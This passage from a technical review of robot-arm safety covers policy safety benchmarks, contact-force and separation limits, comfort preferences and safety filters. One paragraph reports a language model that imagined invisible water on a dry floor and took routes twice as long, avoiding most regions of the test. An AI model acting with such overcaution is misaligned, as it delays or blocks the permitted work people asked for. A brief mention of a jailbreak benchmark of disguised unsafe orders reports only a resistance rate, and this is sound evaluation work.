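| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The most capable of the four policies was also the safest. It did something unsafe in 21% of its runs, compared with 49% for the weakest. Lyu and colleagues infer that safety depends on how well a policy perceives its surroundings and controls the robot, and that filters alone won't provide it. This supports the hope that better policies will avoid more harms without being given a list of them. However, one in eight of the best policy's successes was unsafe, and four policies is a small sample.

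Hot or energized objects were the hardest hazard. OpenVLA-OFT finished safely in 35% of the runs with them, compared with 47% of the runs where the danger lay in the order of the steps. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of spatial precision near the hazard. Another reason may be that a hot pan looks much like a cold one, so a policy needs some information about stoves to avoid the hot one.

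Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test that kind of knowledge directly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which has questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. In one question, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child and keep crushing rubbish.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based the second version on injury reports from American hospitals, which include many accidents that few designers would think of. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from written descriptions 92% of the time on average, but the best models were right only 74% of the time about how an action would affect the risk. Accuracy was also lower on videos than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and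 40% for GPT-5.

The third part of the benchmark is perhaps the most relevant to hard constraints. The model receives a written limit, such as not lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and has to point to the objects in a picture that it may handle. Depending on the model, between 39% and 75% of the answers broke the limit. So a harm can be stated in advance and still happen, because the model doesn't recognize which objects the limit covers. Jindal and colleagues trained a model with 200 extra examples and a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, and it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

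Those models are more than a year old. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports a more recent test, in which eleven models judged from 500 simulated camera images whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95% of the harmless scenes but only 56% of the failures. GPT-5.5 recognized 53% of the failures. Two models labeled every image safe. The researchers concluded that none was reliable enough to define failure for a filter, so they used measured distances instead.

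Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* has since claimed significant gains in following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company says that Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, completes 33% more tasks safely near obstacles and 43% more near people than before. These increases are hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

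On the same day, Google DeepMind published another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains hundreds of disguised unsafe orders. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot, resisted 99.5% of them by the company's count, up from 82% for an earlier model. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The benchmark also concerns deliberate attempts to trick a robot into doing harm, which the request for the mug is not.

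### Hazards outside both the list and the training data

Most of these tests use hazards that the researchers chose and that could have appeared in the models' training data. A test that compares limits with learned trade-offs on harms nobody listed needs hazards that are missing from both the list and the training data. The simplest way to do this is to have other people choose the hazards after the developers have fixed their lists, weights and policies.

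Testers could take some hazards from accident reports published after the models finished training. They could also invent hazards, because training data that covers most of the internet describes nearly every ordinary household accident. For example, they might add a cloth that stains when it gets warm and describe this on a label the robot can read. Balaji and colleagues' damage simulator would suit this test because it tracks what happens to every object and doesn't depend on a list of rules. The testers should also count how often the arm refuses a harmless task or makes a pointless detour, because otherwise a robot that avoids everything would score best. With about 200 scenes for each method, a difference of 10 percentage points in the damage rate would probably not be due to chance.

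If policies trained on people's feedback damaged new kinds of objects about as rarely as familiar ones, the argument that lists are always incomplete would strongly favour learned trade-offs. If limits written on the spot by a language model did better, designers could keep hard constraints without having to foresee every harm. The evidence so far slightly favours the language model's limits. GPT-4o found nearly all of the limits in Brunke and colleagues' test, while the filter that learned its limits from examples mostly failed to protect new objects in the block task. But the two studies used different tasks and measures, and only the block study counted collisions with new objects.

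The testers should include a few hazards that general knowledge would not reveal, such as a plate someone glued together that morning. Every method will fail on these unless the household points them out. The household can do that in one sentence if the arm accepts limits in words, but if the arm learns from pushes, they can correct it only after it has come too close to the plate.

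## Limits and preferences around people

Any designer can foresee that a robot arm might hit somebody, but it is harder to decide how much force, speed or closeness is too much, and whether one limit can suit everyone. The answer depends on the type of harm. An *injury* damages the body. *Pain* can occur without injury, and it begins at different pressures in different people. *Discomfort* doesn't require contact, since an arm that sweeps past someone's face can unsettle them from half a metre away.

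Industrial robot standards set numerical limits to reduce injury and pain. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes two methods that let a robot keep working autonomously near people. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but caps its force and pressure. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it.

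ISO has since moved most of the specification into its main standard for industrial robots. In the current text, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the annex on separation distances is compulsory, while the annex on contact limits is only guidance. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own.

### How hard an arm may touch someone

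DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the contact limits that ISO/TS 15066 uses. The limits distinguish *clamping*, in which the robot traps part of the body, from a *free impact*, in which the body can move away. For most regions, people may experience twice as much force in a free impact:

| Region | Force, clamping | Force, free impact | Pressure, clamping | Impact speed of a 4.3 kg arm |
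|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no allowance | 110 N/cm² | – |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no allowance | 110–130 N/cm² | – |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 0.49 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 0.77 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 0.85 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 0.95 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 1.06 m/s |

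By this measure, ContactRL's threshold of 50 newtons was cautious, at about a third of the clamping limit for a hand. The simulated care robot pressed on a patient's arm with 3 kilonewtons, about 20 times the limit for an arm.

The speeds in the last column are not part of DGUV's table. They come from treating the body as a spring. When the arm hits, its kinetic energy, ½·m·v², compresses the spring until the arm stops. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two energies equal gives

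v = F / √(k·m)

DGUV recommends springs of 75 newtons per millimetre for measuring contact with a hand and 25 for a chest. With a force limit of 280 newtons and an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, as in one of the SARA shield experiments, the arm may hit a hand at up to 280/√(75,000 · 4.3) = 0.49 m/s. The chest has the same force limit but is softer, so the arm may hit it at up to 0.85 m/s. Heavier loads lower these limits, and carrying a 2-kilogram pan reduces the one for a hand to 0.41 m/s.

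This calculation assumes the hand doesn't move. A free hand moves away and absorbs less of the energy, so the arm could hit a 0.6-kilogram hand at about 1.4 m/s before the force reached 280 newtons. If the arm traps the hand against the table, the force limit halves, which lowers the maximum speed to 0.25 m/s, and the motors must also stop pushing.

Protecting the face is harder for a household arm than for a factory arm. SARA shield's limit of 0.23 m/s for a face corresponds to about 130 newtons, twice the clamping limit of 65 newtons. DGUV's table doesn't allow that doubling for the face, and at 65 newtons the speed would be 0.11 m/s. The guide tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the head stays out of the robot's reach, and never to let the eyes or larynx become a point of contact. A factory can keep heads out of reach by restricting the arm's range, but in the mug example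 the person may lean over the table at any moment and put their head where the arm works.

The robot must stay within both the force and pressure limits. On the back of the hand, where the pressure limit is about 200 N/cm², a clamping force of 140 newtons is acceptable only if it spreads over at least 0.7 square centimetres. The contact area of a tool's edge can easily be smaller than that. In DGUV's experience, clamping pressure from edges usually determines how an installation must be designed, and rounding or padding the tool can help more than slowing the arm. Neither limit covers heat, so an arm that meets both could still scald someone with hot coffee.

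### Where the contact limits come from

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the point below which even minor injuries should not occur. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed on 100 volunteers and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the principle behind both limits, which is that unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injuries.

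The pressure limits don't quite achieve this for everyone. DGUV set them at the third quartile of the volunteers' results, the value that three quarters of the results fall below. If that quartile was taken across people, about three quarters of the volunteers would already have felt some pain at the limit. The pain would be mild, because the researchers measured the pressure at which it began.

Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, points out that nobody had verified the force limits on human subjects. It has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum, which hits the body, and an algometer, which presses on it. It used the results to calculate new force and pressure limits for all 29 body locations in ISO/TS 15066.

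Revisions like this are not an argument against having limits. Someone still has to decide how many people may feel pain at the limit, but measurements can then supply the number. A designer who wants to protect sensitive people can choose a lower percentile. A common limit works fairly well for pain, even though people differ, because a low limit usually just makes the arm slower. It works even better for injury, since hardly anyone would accept a broken finger for faster service. But ISO intends its industrial standard for working adults, so a household with children or frail people would need other measurements.

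Under DGUV's rules for measuring contact, inspectors measuring force and pressure may not rely on any restraint in the robot that isn't an approved safety function. They have to switch it off or assume the worst case. They would therefore have to disregard the gentleness of a policy that has learned to touch people gently, such as ContactRL's. They would assess how hard the arm could hit if the policy failed, which would depend on the monitored speed and force limits.

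### How far away an arm has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring calculates how far apart the person and the robot must be for the robot to stop in time. The usual formula is

S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to stop, and it travels a distance B while braking. C is a margin for errors, such as those in a camera's estimate of the person's position.

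Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in another 0.3 seconds, and travels 0.15 metres while braking, and the margin is 0.10 metres. Then

S = 1.6·(0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0·0.1 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.99 m

Almost two thirds of this distance comes from the person's movement, so better brakes or a slower arm help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. At 0.5 m/s with the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and 0.04 metres, and the required distance falls to 0.59 metres. A child running at 3 m/s raises the required distance for the faster arm to 1.55 metres. Thumm and Althoff's shield makes a similar calculation for the space the whole arm sweeps through.

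A person seated at the arm's table is often closer than 0.99 metres, so an arm that hands over mugs also needs contact limits like those in SARA shield.

### A robot that sits down when people approach

In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot designed to work near people. Earlier versions had to stay behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The new robot watches for people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also warns people before it moves, using sounds and lights or other visual signals.

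Agility's Digit 5 robot varies its response with the kind of human presence it detects, the company's technology chief says in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or waits when someone is at a distance, and sometimes sits down if they come very close. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that it may first slow down, and can cut its motors.

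Despite these stages, the behaviour is closer to a fixed rule than to a learned trade-off. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers it. If the controller works as described, the robot would not keep walking towards someone just because its delivery was nearly finished.

Sitting down addresses a hazard that a table-mounted arm doesn't have. An ordinary industrial arm can stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, as an engineer warns in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. If the 129-kilogram Digit 5 has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall could release about 1,100 joules, some 2,000 times the energy at the free-impact limit for a hand. Sitting beforehand lowers the centre of mass, so a fall would release less energy.

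Sitting also takes time. If the robot needed two seconds to sit, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres before it finished. The robot would have to start sitting early, or stop walking first and then sit. Agility hasn't published how much work the robot loses to these pauses. If sitting and getting up again took 20 seconds and someone came close every two minutes, the robot would lose a sixth of its working time. In a quiet aisle the loss might be negligible.

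Stopping the robot when people pass compares more favourably with caging it. Agility's business chief told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. Stopping the robot also lets people use the aisle, which a cage would block. Agility also wants to avoid a version of the rule that switches the robot off, so that somebody has to restart it.

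The rule's weakest part is probably detecting whether a person is there. Agility's detection system uses AI components, and NVIDIA, which supplies its computing hardware, says the two companies will check these components against safety standards before final certification. For industrial safety functions, DGUV's guide sets a standard called performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have logged about 65,000 hours. Even without a dangerous failure, that record would only rule out rates above roughly one in 22,000 hours. Earlier versions also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how well the new robot notices people.

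### Rules for robots outside factories

ISO's industrial limits are not binding on the mug-fetching arm. The 2025 standard excludes consumer products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. ISO (2025) also excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults. A manufacturer of household arms can use the force limits and the distance formula, but cannot claim that following them satisfies a standard for homes.

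ISO 13482, which covers service robots, was first published in 2014, two years before ISO/TS 15066. Robots like Digit 5 fit poorly into the existing categories because they have to keep balancing, so ISO is writing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea, the project officially began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. The standard concerns industrial mobile robots, including two-legged and four-legged ones, so it won't settle the rules for humanoids in homes either.

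As adopted in 2023, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A filter with fixed equations wouldn't fall under this requirement, but a person detector that keeps learning and can trigger an emergency stop probably would. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. If separate limits protect people, a task policy that merely prefers gentle movements doesn't perform a safety function.

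ISO standards are voluntary, but a member of the committee told ZDNet Korea that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. Research may be lagging on standards and on the social side of safety, which includes whether people feel safe. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer examined these two topics.

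### What makes people comfortable

An arm can obey every contact and distance limit and still make people uncomfortable. Vochten, Vanroye and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on handovers in *Specification and Control of Human-Robot Handovers using Constraint-Based Programming*. To avoid discomfort, the robot's average and top speeds should generally be lower than a person's. People also react better, and the handover takes less time, when the robot moves with *minimum jerk* (changing its acceleration as gradually as possible) than when it accelerates steadily, cruises and then brakes. When the robot gives somebody an object, it should keep the object visible as it approaches.

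These recommendations can conflict. A minimum-jerk movement reaches a peak speed of 1.875 times its average. If the arm moves 60 centimetres in 1.5 seconds, its average speed is 0.40 m/s and its peak is 0.75 m/s. An arm that spends a third of that time accelerating, a third cruising and a third braking covers the same distance with a peak of 0.60 m/s. To match that peak, the smooth movement would have to take almost 1.9 seconds. The choice between the smoother movement, the lower peak and the earlier delivery depends on what people prefer.

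Making people more comfortable doesn't always slow the work, though. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), people worked with an arm that planned its movements around theirs and with one that took the shortest path. With the first arm, they finished about 6% sooner, were about 15% further from the robot on average, and felt safer and more comfortable. An arm that predicts where people will reach gets in their way less often, which may explain why both speed and comfort improved.

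Results like these help in choosing factory settings because they show what people prefer on average, but not whether one setting suits everyone. Predictability, like naturalness in the BIRD study, is also hard to reduce to a number.

### A preference within a limit

Setting the same limit on discomfort for everyone would protect a visitor who has never taught the robot anything, and an inspector could check it. But the designer would have to choose a speed and distance that suit nervous people, so everyone else would wait longer for the robot.

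A learned preference can adapt to these differences, but it is a poor way to prevent injury. Someone used to the robot may keep urging it to hurry, and an update rule would lower the weight on their discomfort each time. They may not know how hard the arm could hit them at its new speed, and other people at the table haven't agreed to the change.

The two fit together if the robot learns comfort inside limits on injury and pain. Vochten and colleagues' handover controller has a similar structure. Between 200 and 400 times a second, it solves a problem of this form:

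minimize the weighted sum of squared deviations from the goals, subject to lower limit ≤ joint speeds ≤ upper limit

The goals include following a path towards the object, holding a position and exerting a certain force. These goals often conflict, so the weights determine how much the robot compromises on each one. The joint limits hold whatever the weights are.

During the handover, the position goal pulls the robot's hand back to one spot, while the force goal lets it yield when the person pulls. Together they make the hand behave like a spring whose stiffness is proportional to the weight on position divided by the weight on force. In one direction, the researchers specified a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If this is the stiffness the person feels, moving the hand by 3 centimetres takes 6 newtons, and doubling the weight on position raises this to 12.

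Both forces are far below the 140-newton clamping limit for a hand. The robot can therefore give a firm handover to someone who likes one, or a softer one to someone with weak hands, without coming near the pain limit. Vochten and colleagues enforce limits only on the robot's joints, so a designer would have to add the limit on contact force. They also chose their controller's weights themselves, but it could use weights learned from the person instead.

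The mug-fetching arm can thus learn w3, the weight on discomfort, from pushes or comparisons, while a safety filter caps its speed near people. A person in a hurry can teach the arm to approach their hand at up to 0.49 m/s, if that is the applicable contact limit. A nervous person can teach it to stay below 0.2 m/s. With someone it doesn't know, the arm can start with a high w3 and speed up only if they seem to want that.

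Some people will want a comfort limit to be a hard constraint rather than a preference, and the arm should treat it as one. Someone who has been hit by a machine, for example, might never want the arm within half a metre of their face, however long the detour takes. Such a limit can make sense for one person in their own home even if no single distance suits everyone.

### How to settle the comfort question

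The main unknown is how much people differ in the approach speeds they find comfortable. Suppose the fastest comfortable speed averages 0.50 m/s and follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.03 m/s, a limit of 0.45 m/s would satisfy about 95% of people, and learning individual preferences would hardly be worth the effort. If the standard deviation is 0.15 m/s, satisfying the same share would require a limit of 0.25 m/s, which is half the speed the average person would accept.

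Researchers could measure this by having about 100 people work beside a real arm on several days. The participants should include older people and people who have never used a robot. Children would need a separate study with stricter safeguards. The arm would vary its speed, distance, smoothness and the warning it gives before moving, always within the contact limits. Repeating each setting on different days would separate lasting differences between people from changes in mood or growing familiarity.

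The researchers should then compare a common comfort limit, a learned preference, and a learned preference that starts from cautious settings, keeping the injury and pain limits the same for all three. They should record how long tasks take, how often people flinch or push the arm away, and how many sessions include a moment the person would refuse to repeat. The last measure matters because an average rating can hide one frightening approach among twenty pleasant ones.

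If people's preferences turned out to be similar, or the robot needed dozens of bad approaches to learn them, a common comfort limit would be better. If preferences differed widely but stayed stable, the robot should learn them. If they changed from day to day, people would need an easy way to adjust the robot on the spot, such as saying "slower", because yesterday's pushes would be a poor guide to what they want today.

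## What limits cost and when they fail

A filter that caps the arm's speed near people keeps injury out of the trade-off between comfort and delay, but it may not work reliably in a kitchen. It protects only what its cameras and models cover, and it may delay a task by keeping the arm still. When a glass is on one side of the arm and a hand is on the other, two limits can require opposite movements.

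### Guarding the whole scene

AEGIS guards only the gripper, and only against a single obstacle. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that guards every moving part of the arm against all objects that the task doesn't require the arm to touch. Like VLPSA, the filter treats a held mug as part of the arm.

They compared this filter with five simpler ones and with no filter at all. Every version used the same VLA, π0.5, and the same 1,600 runs on the SafeLIBERO benchmark. A run counts as undisturbed if no object outside the task moves by more than a centimetre. The middle column adds up the safe and unsafe successes, which the paper lists separately:

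| What the filter guards | Undisturbed | Completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.3% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Gripper, against one named obstacle (AEGIS) | 70.9% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| The same, with a newer image model | 72.9% | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| Gripper, against all objects | 82.8% | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Gripper and held object, with closer-fitting shapes | 68.4% | 64.5% | 47.0% |
| Whole arm without the held object, with closer-fitting shapes | 77.5% | 61.0% | 46.3% |
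| Whole arm and held object (WBAG) | 97.4% | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Most of the gap between 97% and 59% doesn't come from the filter, since the unfiltered policy also completed only 59% of its runs. The filter changed how the robot failed. Without a filter, 39% of all runs ended in failure with something knocked out of place, compared with only 2% with WBAG.

A run can be free of collisions and still fail, because a filter blocks bad movements without supplying good ones. If the policy misses the mug's handle, the filter won't correct its grip. A filter can also cause failures by blocking the way to the target or using up time on a detour. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) adds that a VLA sends its commands in batches and doesn't take the filter's corrections into account until the next batch, so it may continue with a plan that no longer fits.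 With Agarwal's filter, which guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, harmless failures rose from 1.5% to 21.9% of runs on stationary scenes, while the completion rate hardly changed.

Guarding more objects lowers completion rates on some tasks. In the SafeLIBERO group that varies the instruction, the filter that guards one named obstacle and uses the newer image model completed 85% of its runs, while WBAG completed 58%. WBAG was still almost 19 percentage points behind when only undisturbed successes were counted.

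Limits seem to lower completion rates partly because they represent objects with crude shapes. When Zhen and colleagues extended the gripper's filter from one obstacle to all of them, completions fell from 63.7% to 50.6%. That filter wraps each object in an ellipsoid, and the smallest ellipsoid around a rectangular carton has 2.7 times the carton's volume. If the carton is 7 centimetres wide, the ellipsoid extends 2.6 centimetres beyond each side. Two such cartons 15 centimetres apart then leave a gap of only 10 centimetres, which is too narrow for a gripper that needs 12. The three versions with closer-fitting shapes all completed at least 60% of their runs, although they differ from the ellipsoid version in other ways.

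WBAG also had information that a household robot wouldn't get, because the simulator identified the target, the destination and their supports for every filter. On a real table, software would have to identify these objects, and if it misclassified the wine glass as part of the task, the filter would stop protecting the glass. The proof also doesn't cover the moment of grasping, when the held object starts to count as part of the arm. If a mug stands too close to the glass, grasping the mug immediately breaks the limit.

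### Objects that move, hide or go unrecognized

Standard barrier filters implicitly assume a complete view of the surroundings, as *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested what happens when the view goes out of date. They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared a filter that measures the obstacle's position once, at the start, with one that updates it at every step. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the collision rates were:

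| | Obstacle stays put | Obstacle moves |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% |
| Position measured once | 21% | 71% |
| Position updated at every step | 27% | 27% |

The first filter received the exact starting position from the simulator, and a 1.5-second movement made it nearly useless. The second filter did slightly worse on stationary obstacles, probably because it had to process images itself and infer the VLA's target object from the VLA's internal signals.

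Agarwal separated the sources of error more finely in a test where the obstacle slid 30 centimetres and stopped. The arm disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without a filter, in 30.3% with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, and in 22.4% with one that tracked it by camera. When the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the rate was still 18.4%, so better cameras could have removed only about four more percentage points. The filter doesn't guard the elbow, approximates how the forearm will move, and treats the obstacle as stationary between updates. Any of these could explain some of the remaining collisions. The test is also strict, counting any displacement above a millimetre.

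Filters tolerate small position errors fairly well. When Agarwal shifted the estimated position of a stationary obstacle by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 centimetres it kept 73%. The typical error on stationary scenes was about 2 centimetres. Naming the wrong object is worse because it leaves the real hazard unprotected. This happened in 6 of 624 runs, always with the same plausible but wrong name, but the overall collision rate didn't reveal the mistake because it was the same as when the filter received corrected names.

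An object can also be out of view. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose filter uses only detected cars, which can let it reach a position where it can't avoid a hidden one. The same could happen at the table if a hand moving at 2 m/s emerges from behind a cereal box 30 centimetres from the arm. The hand would reach the arm in 0.15 seconds, but the arm might need 0.2 seconds to stop.

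*OcclusionCBF* addresses this by allowing for every place a hidden obstacle might be and keeping a backup manoeuvre available. The arm would have to slow down near anything that could hide a hand. If stopping time is proportional to speed, it would have to pass the cereal box at three quarters of its usual speed, which seems a small reduction. Anticipating movement needn't reduce performance. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026), a filter that estimated how obstacles were moving had fewer collisions and more successes than one that ignored their speed.

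These failures are a reason to distrust claims of guaranteed safety, but not to leave out the filter. A policy with learned trade-offs relies on the same cameras. It may sometimes react to an object that a detector misses, because it doesn't need a list of labelled objects. But in both studies the VLA collided more often without a filter than with one that used outdated positions, though nobody had trained the VLA to avoid obstacles.

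### The freezing robot problem

Wider margins and allowances for hands hidden from view leave the arm less room to move. For robots moving through crowds, this can lead to what *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe and the robot stops.

One cause is growing uncertainty about where people will go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious predictions for everyone nearby can together block every path. At a small table, a single person can have this effect. A hand that moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere on a table one metre wide within half a second. If the arm needs a full second to reach the mug and may only take a path that avoids every place the hand could be, it will never start moving.

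Better predictions don't fully solve the problem. The same paper cites the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going, unless it also accounts for people making room for it. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) therefore builds cooperation into its predictions. This makes sense at the table, where someone who asked for a mug will usually move their hand out of the way. But a limit that relies on cooperation won't protect someone who doesn't move. It seems better to use expected cooperation to choose a path and to enforce the limit with a separate check that the arm can stop in time, like Thumm and Althoff's shield. That check only has to cover where the hand could move before the arm stops, which is a smaller area than the whole table.

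*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent freezing by predicting pedestrians' paths and marking out the zone where the robot might get stuck. But a robot can lose a lot of time without stopping completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance became three times worse as crowds grew from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze only at 0.55. A test of a household arm should therefore record delays as well as complete stops.

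Limits that a language model writes can also cause pointless detours. In a navigation test in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026), Claude Opus 5 assumed that a dry floor had a film of water too thin to see and chose a route twice as long. Its judgements agreed best with the researchers', but it avoided 91% of the regions in the test, compared with 82% for the paper's proposed method.

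Designers can reduce freezing by adding fewer limits. *ProbeAct* (2026), which presents a method for helping VLAs recover from failed attempts, notes that a permanent no-go zone for every small error restricts the robot too much and lowers its success rate. So after a first failure, the method only pushes the arm back and lets the VLA try again. It also switches its filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object. This frees the arm to complete the task, but it would also remove the protection when the mug might hit the glass.

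### Planning ahead and backing out

A filter that corrects one command at a time can steer the arm into a position from which the task is hard to finish. *Model predictive control* plans a short series of movements, carries out the first, then plans again. But a plan that covers only a third of a second can look safe and still end with the arm moving too fast to stop in time.

In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) require each plan to end in a state with a positive safety value, meaning that the arm can still avoid harm from there. Before the arm moves, the planner chooses the movements that bring it closest to its goal while meeting this requirement.

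They simulated a seven-joint arm that had to carry a heavy load past a cylinder with weakened motors. The table shows the share of 100 runs without a collision. The filter uses the same learned safety value as the new method, and each planned step lasts 0.04 seconds:

| Steps planned | Planning alone | Planning with a filter | Safety value in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 83% | 81% |
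| 10 | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% |

In simulation, the new method was no safer overall than the filter, though in its collision-free runs it kept the arm further from the cylinder and, in four of the five settings, slightly closer to its goal. On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, it avoided a collision in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for planning alone. That is promising, but with so few trials the difference from the filter could be due to chance.

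In theory, a safe plan always exists if the arm starts in a safe state and the safety value is exact. But here a neural network estimated the value, and the planner often couldn't find a plan that satisfied the limit. Of the new method's 83 collisions in simulation, 72 happened after the planner had failed to find such a plan, even though the network had estimated that the arm was safe beforehand. A limit can therefore fail because the software doesn't find a solution in time, even where one exists.

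In *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it will happen. About once a second, a small controller decides whether to continue, save the arm's current position, or return to an earlier position that seemed safe. After a return, the VLA generates new commands. Because its output is partly random, the arm may take a better path the second time.

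The researchers tested this on 24 simulated tasks, with 384 runs for each method. The results for π0, an earlier version of π0.5, were:

| | Completed | Collided, got stuck or lost control | Dropped, toppled or disturbed an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New command without going back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Return to an earlier position | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

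Stopping permanently at the first sign of danger brought the success rate close to zero, so how a robot responds to danger greatly affects how much task success it loses to safety. Lou and colleagues also tested SafeLoop on real robot arms folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same.

These results don't show how long the tasks took, because the step limit in simulation counts only the VLA's own steps and not the time spent going back. Returning the arm to an earlier position also can't undo damage such as a broken glass. Although SafeLoop intervenes while the robot moves, it is a learned trade-off rather than a hard constraint, because its controller learned when to go back from a weighted reward covering progress, hazards and unnecessary interventions.

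### When safety and success rise together

As in the AEGIS tests, a filter that prevents collisions can also raise the success rate. Agarwal's results suggest that this happens mainly where collisions would otherwise be very common:

| What the obstacle does | Collisions without a filter | Completed without a filter | Completed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 83% | 54% | 60% |
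| Moves in a small circle | 79% | 66% | 67% |
| Slides 5 cm and stops | 73% | 56% | 55% |
| Moves back and forth over 30 cm | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Slides 15 cm and stops | 53% | 65% | 58% |
| Slides 30 cm and stops | 46% | 68% | 65% |

When the obstacle often moved out of the way by itself, the filter prevented fewer collisions, and its detours stopped more runs from completing the task than the filter saved. Averaged over all six cases, the filter lowered collisions from 66% to 27% and completions from 63% to 61%. On a real arm, where Agarwal moved the obstacle by hand, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without, and completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

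Safety and success conflict most when the task requires the arm to enter the space that the limit protects. If the mug stands 5 centimetres from the glass and the arm has to keep 10 centimetres away, the arm can't fetch the mug, however good its cameras are. The household then has to move the glass or accept a smaller margin. On most tables the arm can go around the protected space, so the limit mainly delays it.

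### When one limit requires breaking another

Suppose the arm is hovering between the glass, on its left, and someone's hand, on its right. It is 15 centimetres from each and must keep at least 10 centimetres from both. As in the earlier example, a control barrier function with α at 2 allows each gap to shrink by at most 0.10 m/s. The hand is approaching at 0.40 m/s, so the arm has to move left at 0.30 m/s or more. If u is its speed to the left, the filter has to solve

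minimize ½·(u − u_policy)², subject to u ≤ 0.10 and u ≥ 0.30

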